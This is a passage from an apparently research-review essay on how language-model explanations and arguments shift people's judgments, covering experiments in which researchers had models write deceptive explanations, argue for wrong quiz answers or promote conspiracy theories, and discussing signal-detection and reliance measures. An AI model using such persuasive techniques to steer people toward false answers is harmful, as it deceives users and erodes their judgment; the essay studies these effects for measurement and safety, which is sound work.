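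A visible contradiction roughly cancelled the effect of having an explanation, but about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that the response itself refuted. Because the contradictions were not planned, they involve only three questions, which may differ from the other nine in other ways. The third was whether the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, and some participants may already have known that echidnas also lay eggs.

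### Explanations written to mislead

Someone who wants to mislead people can have a model write many explanations for a wrong answer and keep the best. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did roughly this with GPT-3, a model released in 2020, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). They generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 news headlines. After ranking and checking the explanations, they kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

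Their 589 participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from the AI system and could then change their ratings. Some saw only labels ("This is false"), while others also saw explanations ("This is false because..."). Everyone saw a mix of right and wrong labels. This design separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of its label. These were the average ratings after feedback, calculated here from the paper's regression coefficients.

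| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The labels accounted for most of the change in ratings. People who saw a true headline labeled false rated it one point lower than people who saw it labeled true, and a deceptive explanation lowered the rating by another quarter of a point. When wrong labels came with explanations, people rated the false headlines higher on average than the true ones. Danry and colleagues report that explanations significantly increased the effect of wrong labels for both kinds of headline. In a parallel experiment in which 610 people judged trivia statements, wrong labels again had large effects, but explanations did not significantly increase them.

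According to the paper's title, deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. In an analysis that was not preregistered, ratings did change about 0.3 to 0.4 points more after deceptive explanations. But most people had presumably started out leaning toward the correct answer, which left honest explanations less room to change their ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point when an honest explanation confirms their view, but down three when a deceptive one contradicts it. So the result doesn't show that false reasons are more convincing than true ones.

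Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be correct. For example, it would be invalid to argue that a headline about a mayor's arrest must be true because the city has a mayor. When false headlines came with deceptive explanations, people rated them 0.35 points lower if the explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

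The paper concludes that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines don't affect people. This overstates its results, because ratings after such explanations were about 0.57 points higher than after invalid honest ones. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the text restricts this analysis to people who saw explanations, but the table lists the full number of ratings, including those from people who saw only labels. Still, the result fits the one on contradictions, because in both experiments some readers noticed that the reasons didn't support the answer.

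People who thought they knew a topic well were, if anything, more inclined to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause, but participants rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so the explanation may have made them feel they knew the topic. Scores on a test of careful thinking made no significant difference.

A conversation gives a model more chances to persuade than a fixed text. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had 888 people take a quiz with ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. During the quiz, 354 people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 chatted with another person and 180 worked alone. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the chat partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer.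 Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. The researchers warned quiz takers that their chat partner's input might not be helpful.

When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, they chose that one 45.7% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so 45.7% overstates how often Claude misled them. But Claude's side was drawn at random, so the questions should have been equally hard on average for both sides. Switching Claude to the wrong side therefore lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 54.3%, a drop of 34 points, compared with about 20 points for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues also report that Claude's deceptive arguments left people less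 accurate than those who took the quiz alone, and its truthful ones left them more accurate.

Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to quiz takers discovering that the model was unreliable. After analyzing the chats, they suggest that Claude was more persuasive than the humans because it expressed more conviction, but they did not test this by varying conviction.

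AI can also move belief in conspiracy theories in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told several frontier models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. Belief rose or fell substantially according to the model's instructions, and arguments against the theory had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them. However, arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguments for one.

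### Persuasion without an answer key

A change of attitude is not in itself a move toward error, although research on political persuasion is often cited as evidence that AI misleads people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and practiced for hours. This is strong evidence that frontier systems can change people's minds in conversation, but it doesn't establish whether those people ended up better or worse informed.

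Suppose someone's support for a carbon tax rises from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale after such a conversation. They may have learned an accurate fact about emissions, believed an invented one, or realized that they care more about future generations than they had thought. The score would be the same in all three cases, so a researcher would have to check the claims made in the conversation and find out which of them moved the person. If the remaining disagreement is about values, it may not involve an error.

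Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage to how much information they could supply quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. More information may give people better grounds for changing their minds, but only if it is accurate and relevant. Costello and colleagues had models argue both sides of a factual question, which gives clearer evidence of whether people are being misled. If people move toward whichever side the model argues, at least some of them must be moving away from the truth.

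### Why the results differ

Results differed between experiments partly because some answers were easier to check than others. Anyone who read Theta's figures for Brazil could have divided one by the other to check the answer. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could draw on what they already knew, which may be why they followed Claude to the right answer about twice as often as to the wrong one. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' task had much less to check. A student who studies little and misses many classes may still pass, so a prediction can be wrong even when its facts are accurate and its reasoning is sensible. Palod and colleagues' exam problems could be checked in principle, but most participants didn't know enough to check them.

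The experiments also differ in whether the explanations were meant to mislead. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote explanations supporting its own predictions, without being told to defend wrong ones. By contrast, Danry and colleagues chose their deceptive explanations from a larger set, and Liu and colleagues told Claude to steer people toward wrong answers. Those two experiments are better evidence of how someone could use a model to mislead people than of how its ordinary mistakes affect them. Kim and colleagues' experiment falls in between. They asked GPT-4o to explain answers they knew were wrong, but they report that its responses resembled those it gave when simply asked the question.

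The overall effect on accuracy depends heavily on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, Kim and colleagues' figures for responses without sources imply that explanations change people's accuracy by

11.0*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*) percentage points.

In their experiment *p* was 0.5, which gives a gain of 3.2 points. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be 9.4 points. Explanations would lower accuracy only if the model were right less than about 29% of the time. Whether explanations help more than source texts also depends on *p*. By Si and colleagues' figures, people do better with explanations than with Wikipedia paragraphs when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Their model was right 78% of the time, and people scored 74% with explanations and 73% with the paragraphs.

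These calculations assume that people would treat a more accurate model the same way and that its mistakes would be no harder to spot. The first assumption is doubtful if people learn about the model's record. The models in the experiments with fixed explanations, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, are much less capable than those of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts on newer models and found the explanations similar enough to the originals that they expect much the same results, but they did not test the new explanations on people.

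A more accurate model would raise people's scores even if they became no better at noticing its mistakes. In the 90% example, they would still accept about 83% of the wrong answers that came with explanations. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations improve people's judgment. Showing that requires a separate measure of how well people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

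## How can persuasion be told apart from better judgment when one answer is right?

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one group saw only DeepSeek R1's answers to exam problems, while another also read arguments for and against each answer. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers overall, but the group that read the arguments accepted more of the right answers (67.7% versus 60.4%) and fewer of the wrong ones (46.9% versus 54.2%).

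An explanation can also make people accept more answers without helping them tell which are right. Researchers therefore need to measure both how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general.

### Discrimination and response bias

Both measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people who get advice from an AI system. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of right answers that people accept, and the *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of wrong answers they accept.

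The theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The reader accepts an answer if the impression is stronger than some cut-off. *Discrimination*, written *d'*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

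*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above the average. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, *d'* is 0. *c* is negative if they tend to accept answers and positive if they tend to reject them.

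Suppose a reader accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Then z(*H*) is 0.5 and z(*F*) is −0.5, so *d'* is 1 and *c* is 0. Now suppose a warm, confident style makes every answer seem one standard deviation more likely to be right. The reader then accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, so *d'* is still 1 but *c* has fallen to −1. This is pure persuasion, because the style has made the reader more accepting without making right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

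In this example, the gap between *H* and *F* shrinks from 38 to 24 percentage points. If half the answers are right, the share of correct judgments falls from 69% to 62%. Someone who looked only at the gap or at accuracy would conclude that the reader had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of language models' own decisions, treats a rise in both *H* and *F* as a sign of response bias, and a fall in *H* with a rise in *F* as a sign of lost discrimination. This is a useful quick first check, but discrimination can improve while both rates rise if *H* rises enough.

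Persuasion can be separated from better judgment this way only if a change in people's readiness to accept an answer does not also change their discrimination, *d'*. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this in language models that judged whether texts were AI-written. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved their cut-off for calling a text AI-written in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discrimination roughly unchanged. Because the test used language models, it only indirectly supports applying the theory to people.

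### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues assigned 25 participants to each of five conditions. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation. DeepSeek V3 wrote both kinds of explanation. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

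One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. The two-sided explanation first worked through the calculus. Its case against the answer then listed mistakes a solver could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would give π²/4 + 2, but did not identify any that R1 had made. A reader who noticed this had some reason to accept the answer, because if R1 had been wrong, the case against it could have included a real mistake.

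The paper doesn't calculate *d'* or *c*, but both can be calculated from its acceptance rates. Its own measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the problem | *H* | *F* | *d'* | *c* | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |
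| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |

The table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improved discrimination. Every kind of explanation had a higher *d'* than the answer alone, and the full trace did as well as the two-sided explanation.

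People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones in both the two-sided and summary conditions than they did with the answer alone, although the paper describes the two-sided condition as the only one with both effects. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers.

If the one-sided explanation had only made people more accepting, *d'* would have stayed at 0.16, and *F* would have risen from 54% to about 69% as *H* rose from 60% to 74%. Instead, *F* rose only to 58%. For the full trace, the same calculation predicts an *F* of about 70%, but the actual figure was 54%.

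The full trace and the two-sided explanation differ mainly in response bias. Compared with readers of the two-sided explanation, readers of the trace accepted about 7 percentage points more of the right answers and about 7 more of the wrong ones. Because half the answers were right, these differences cancelled out, and the paper reports the same accuracy for both groups, 60.4%.

### How much could be chance?

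The percentages are consistent with 96 right and 96 wrong answers in the answer-only and two-sided conditions, and 100 of each in the other three. With so few judgments, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 5 percentage points for a single rate and about 7 points for the difference between two conditions. The main text includes no significance tests.

The largest difference in *d'*, between the full trace and the answer alone, is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so it could be zero. Combining all four explanation conditions gives a *d'* of about 0.48, but the difference from the answer alone is only about 1.6 standard errors. The results suggest, but don't establish, that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and they can't rank the four kinds of explanation.

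People accepted more right answers with one-sided explanations (about 14 points more) and with full traces (about 15 points more). These are the best-supported differences, at roughly twice their standard errors. Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, about one standard error, so this experiment alone can't rule out chance. The drop is plausible, though, because Si and colleagues also found less overreliance among people who read both sides.

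The real uncertainty is probably larger than calculated. All these calculations treat the judgments as independent, but each participant made eight of them, and half concerned the same four problems.

The small number of problems also makes it hard to calculate *d'* for each person. Someone who accepts all four right answers has an *H* of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) to measure how well people told AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Pooling everyone's judgments, as in the table, avoids the problem but ignores differences between people's cut-offs.

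### Why "false trust" is a poor measure of discrimination

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw the answer without an explanation. Yet they write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they suggest that the people who saw no explanation knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones from the answer alone. If so, the explanations helped the other groups do this.

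Another problem is that the measure depends on how often the model is right. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and the people who saw only answers had kept the same *H* and *F*, their false trust would have fallen from 47.3% to about 9%, even though their ability to spot a wrong answer would not have changed.

False trust also depends on how cautious people are. If half the answers are right, the reader who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a false trust of 31%, meaning that 31% of the answers they accept are wrong. A more cautious reader with the same *d'* might accept 31% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. This reader's false trust would be only about 18%, although they are no better at telling the answers apart and reject most of the right ones.

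Being cautious is not always wise. Under the theory's assumptions, and if both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best cut-off is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d'*

where *p* is the share of answers that are right. For *p* = 0.9 and *d'* = 0.54, this gives about −4, which means accepting practically everything. Such a reader would judge 90% of the answers correctly. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, readers of the full trace would judge about 72% correctly and readers of the two-sided explanation about 66%. The balance changes if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with the dose of a drug.

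*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the payoff people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the payoff they lose by failing to tell when they should follow it.

### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of full traces. Readers can use the percentages that Palod and colleagues report for these groups to calculate how many answers people accepted.

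| Shown with the answer | Found helpful: right answers accepted | Found helpful: wrong answers accepted | Not helpful: right answers accepted | Not helpful: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 66 of 84 | 49 of 82 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 18 |
| Two-sided explanation | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 |
| Summary of the trace | 55 of 66 | 44 of 62 | 11 of 34 | 7 of 38 |
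| Full trace | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When participants found a full trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, a *d'* of about 0.2. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 53% and 22%, a *d'* of about 0.8. For two-sided explanations, the pattern reversed. When participants found them helpful, they accepted 73% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, and when they didn't, they accepted about half of each.

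This supports the paper's view of traces better than its overall comparison does. People who felt they had followed a trace accepted nearly any answer it led to. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept its answer. The groups are also small and self-selected.

People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may depend on how much of an explanation they can check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. A person can trace the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. Highlighting the words that led a model to call a film review positive doesn't allow a similar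 check, because the rest of the review may still be negative.

The exam problems fall in between. Participants who said they might solve a problem with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with the two-sided explanation, 61.7% with the full trace and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 56.7%, 58.9% and 46.7%. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure of their ability, but those who felt least able did slightly better with the trace. The differences between the two kinds of explanation are again too small to favor either one.

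### Measuring answers before and after advice

People can accept an answer without being persuaded by its explanation. A participant who already thought that the integral was π²/4 − 2 would accept R1's answer without needing the explanation. In most cases, participants gave no answer of their own first, so Palod and colleagues couldn't tell those who already agreed from those the explanation had persuaded.

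Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them answer again. They leave out cases in which the advice matches the first answer. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also explains, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues then calculate two shares:

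Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and an AI system disagrees with 80 of their answers. The system is right in 40 of these cases, and the person is right in the other 40. The table shows what might happen with three different AI explanations.

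| Explanation | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Answers switched | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 |
| B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 24 |
| C | 36 of 40 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 |

A and B produce the same number of revisions, but A's readers switch at random while B's usually switch when they should. C corrects the most mistakes, so a researcher who looked only at corrections would prefer it, but it also leads people to give up 28 right answers. Campagner and colleagues (2026) list the plain switch rate, the number of switches divided by the number of initial disagreements, alongside the two shares. That rate can't be used to distinguish A from B in the example because it is the same for both.

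Studies of numerical estimates often use another measure, weight on advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, reads advice of 600 and settles on 500, the weight is 0.5 whether the jar holds 400 or 600. Because the measure doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong advice, *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, proposed measuring reliance on each separately.

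### The measures in use

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from an older kind of text classifier, not a language model, and the explanation was a set of highlighted words instead of written reasons. Each participant judged 16 reviews, which the researchers chose so that half the advice was wrong.

When the advice was right, people corrected 38.9% of their mistakes with highlights and 29.6% without them (p = 0.05). When the advice was wrong, they kept 69.5% of their right answers with highlights and 71.9% without them (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights didn't simply make people follow the advice more often, because people would then also have given up significantly more right answers.

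Highlights may still have reduced the share of right answers people kept, by too little for the experiment to detect. Without highlights, people switched after 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. The 71.9% of right answers they kept after wrong advice therefore mostly reflects a tendency to stick with first answers, rather than good resistance to wrong advice. With highlights, they switched after 38.9% of the right advice and 30.6% of the wrong advice. The gap widened by about 7 points, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the change in the gap is only slightly larger than its own standard error.

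Accuracy is stronger evidence. It rose by 2.5 points after advice with highlights and fell by 1.6 points after advice without them, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Participants could not have improved by following more advice indiscriminately, because the advice was right only half the time and their first answers were right about 55% of the time.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used nearly the same measures with GPT-4o. Its 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. Everyone answered first and then read GPT-4o's advice. A comparison group saw an unmodified answer with an explanation. For the others, the researchers added a reminder to verify the information, highlighted words with higher model uncertainty, or left out the answer so that readers had to work it out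 from the explanation.

On the logic questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting each made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. But people also tended to follow right advice less often, so some of the improvement came from greater caution. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice, and it didn't do so on the estimates. Caution alone can also raise this ratio. Of two readers with a *d'* of 1, one who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a ratio of 2.2, while one who accepts 31% and 7% has a ratio of about 4.6.

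Bo and colleagues also define resistance to wrong advice differently from Schemmer and colleagues, who count only people who were right to begin with. The logic questions had five options, so a participant and GPT-4o could give different wrong answers. If the participant then kept their own wrong answer, Bo and colleagues counted this as correct self-reliance. Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, so many of the cases counted as correct self-reliance probably ended in a wrong answer.

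A higher "appropriate reliance" score can also reflect persuasion rather than better judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Like overall accuracy, however, the score can rise simply because people follow more advice that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 points when people saw a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw it broken down by type of input. But explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.39 and 0.40 in two analyses). The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

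Asking for an answer first also has a drawback. Schemmer and colleagues note that people may become attached to their first answer, or may think harder than they would if the advice came straight away. Both would reduce switching. People who ask a chatbot a question often haven't answered it themselves, so the method may understate the effect of advice on them.

### Why these measures need a known right answer

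To calculate *H* and *F*, a researcher has to sort the model's answers into right and wrong. The before-and-after measures also require sorting people's first answers. Without an answer key, the researcher can count revisions but can't tell which ones are corrections.

An answer key that lists only one of several valid labels would give misleading results. For example, the reader of the GPS article who wavered between the moral and legal frames might switch to the legal one. That switch would count as a corrected mistake if the key listed only "legality", but as giving in to wrong advice if it listed only "morality".

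Fok and Weld raise a related problem with judging reliance by results. Suppose two loan applications are identical and an AI system predicts that neither applicant will default, but one does. A bank officer who accepted both predictions relied on the system appropriately once and inappropriately once if judged by the outcomes, even though the officer couldn't have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate if the system was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know. This standard is fairer to the officer, but estimating how likely the system is to be right still requires a record of cases with known answers.

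*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Someone deciding whether to move closer to an aging parent may change their mind after reading a model's explanation, and later events may never show that either choice was wrong. An explanation could still be plainly bad, for instance if it relied on a sister the person doesn't have. Researchers could measure how often people accept answers that an item clearly doesn't support, but they would first have to establish which answers it does support.

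## What do explanations do to judgments of degree and interpretation?

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta and colleagues measured how far a model's arguments move people's common-sense judgments, such as whether a bedroom is a likely place to listen to talk radio in private. They took 50 questions from Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations, and 50 from CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. They paired each question once with its official answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong option, which gave 200 question-answer pairs.

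The researchers prompted GPT-4o to argue for and against each answer in up to two sentences, defending its side "no matter what" and being as creative as it needed to be. People then rated each answer as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study of the same questions, *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024).

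The table gives the average ratings, with the change from the no-argument rating in brackets. The no-argument column is calculated by subtracting the reported changes from the ratings.

| Answer rated | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, Social IQa | 4.11 | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.72 (−1.39) | 3.36 (−0.75) |
| Right, CommonsenseQA | 4.35 | 3.91 (−0.44) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 3.70 (−0.65) |
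| Wrong, Social IQa | 2.34 | 2.81 (+0.47) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 2.39 (+0.05) |
| Wrong, CommonsenseQA | 2.41 | 2.86 (+0.45) | 1.96 (−0.45) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

Arguments against right answers changed ratings the most, by more than a full point on both benchmarks. Arguments for wrong options raised those options' ratings by almost half a point. Oddly, arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings.

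The comparison between arguments for and against the same answer is the most reliable, because both sets of ratings come from the same study. For right answers, people who read GPT-4o's supporting argument gave ratings 1.12 points higher on Social IQa and 0.63 points higher on CommonsenseQA than people who read its opposing argument. For wrong options, the differences were 0.96 and 0.90 points.

These are differences between sets of ratings, not revisions by individuals, because the experiment did not ask people for a rating before showing them an argument. This undermines Palta and colleagues' conclusion that people's initial assessments have a strong anchoring effect. Their evidence is that for each extra point in an answer's no-argument rating, the change after an argument was about half a point lower, but the raters had not recorded an initial assessment. An average of five ratings also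 partly reflects chance, so answers that scored unusually high in the earlier study would tend to score lower with new raters even if nobody read an argument.

### Why supporting arguments lowered the ratings of right answers

Palta and colleagues suggest why arguing that an answer is plausible can lower its rating. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people expect a speaker to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. One question said that a teacher was playing an upright piano and explaining a song to her students, and asked where they were. GPT-4o argued that "music room" was plausible because schools usually keep their pianos there, and the answer's average rating fell by a full point. Since the argument is obvious, a reader may suspect that the answer is less certain than it looked, and take "plausible" to mean "at most plausible".

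The scale may have contributed. The instructions asked people to consider the explanation, and the scale's midpoint, 3, was labeled "plausible". Someone who fully agreed that a music room was plausible might choose 3, even if they would have chosen 5 without the explanation. Palta and colleagues did not test either account, but they could by having GPT-4o argue that the answer is "very likely" instead.

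Part of the drop may also come from the comparison with older data. The 50 right answers from Social IQa averaged 4.11 without an argument, but the right answers to all 125 Social IQa questions in the 2024 study averaged only 3.86. If the 50 scored high partly by luck, new raters would have scored them lower even without an argument. This could account for some of the 0.26-point drop on Social IQa. It is less likely to explain the 0.44-point drop on CommonsenseQA, where the two averages were closer (4.35 and 4.23).

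Five of the six comparisons with the no-argument ratings were significant, and the exception was supporting arguments on Social IQa (p = 0.069). But none of these comparisons directly tests the drop in ratings for right answers, because each appears to combine right and wrong options, whose ratings moved in opposite directions after supporting arguments.

### How language models' ratings differed

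Palta and colleagues also gave the arguments to 17 language models, eight from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o1 and o3-mini, and nine others that included versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1. Supporting arguments raised the models' average ratings of right answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points, depending on the benchmark and the group of models. They raised the ratings of wrong options by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings of wrong options.

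Arguments against right answers lowered the OpenAI models' ratings by about 1.7 points and the other models' by 1.1 to 1.2, which is close to the effect on people. Palta and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI models reacted more strongly because they favor text written by GPT-4o.

Unlike people, models did not rate right answers lower after reading a supporting argument. This fits Grice's account if people read a hint of doubt into an unnecessary argument and models don't. But the no-argument ratings for models came from the same models, while those for people came from a separate study, which could partly explain the contrast.

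### Useful reminders and bad arguments

People still rated right answers above wrong ones on average with every kind of argument, but the gap narrowed. On Social IQa, it fell from 1.77 points without arguments to about 1.0 with supporting arguments, 0.87 with opposing arguments, and 0.97 with both. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 1.94 points without arguments to about 1.0 with supporting arguments, 1.32 with opposing arguments, and 1.46 with both.

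These figures compare answers that received the same treatment, but a model that defends a wrong answer is more likely to argue for that answer and against the right one. On Social IQa, wrong options with a supporting argument averaged slightly higher (2.81) than right answers with an opposing argument (2.72). On CommonsenseQA, the right answers still averaged higher, 3.28 to 2.86. For the language models, the wrong options led by 0.7 to 0.9 points on both benchmarks. People rated the options separately, and they might do better if they saw both side by side.

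Some of the changes in ratings were reasonable. One question described a police officer who had pulled a driver over for speeding, and one wrong answer was that the officer would want to run away from the driver. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that the driver might become dangerous. That could happen, so anyone who had rated the answer "impossible" would be right to change it to "technically possible". The average rating rose by 0.8 points, even though raters also saw the argument that running away would be unprofessional.

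Other changes are harder to defend. In one item, Riley has wrapped a blanket around their arms to keep warm, and the question asks what Riley needed to do before this. The right answer is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o argued that this was implausible because Riley already had the blanket, so any fetching "must have already occurred". But the question asks what happened earlier, so this argument supports the right answer. Yet the average rating fell by 3.2 points, so it ended at 1.8 or lower.

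Ratings of single items also vary by chance. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to argue against "library" as a place to find many clothing stores, but it argued against "mall" instead. Its argument never mentioned libraries, yet the rating of "library" rose by 0.6 points. The examples show what can happen, but with five raters per item, they can't show how often people responded to a useful reminder and how often to a bad argument.

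The official answers are not completely reliable either. In the 2024 study, Palta and colleagues found that the official answer was not the one people rated most plausible in 22.4% of the 250 questions. One question asks how Ash would feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8 out of 5, but the official answer is one of the other two options, "relieved" and "accomplished". Raters also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for Social IQa and 0.64 for CommonsenseQA. An argument that raises the rating of a supposedly wrong option may therefore sometimes lead people to a better answer than the benchmark's.

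### Suggested labels without explanations

A model can change people's interpretations without giving any reasons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions. Five people labeled each quote, choosing all that applied, or none, from 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" for people who had influenced a health decision. The preregistered experiment had 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations, though the abstract of the conference version lists 350 annotators.

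Some annotators worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as a list of "suggested tags", as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form. None of the annotators saw an explanation, so the experiment measures the effect of suggestions alone, not of arguments like those about common sense.

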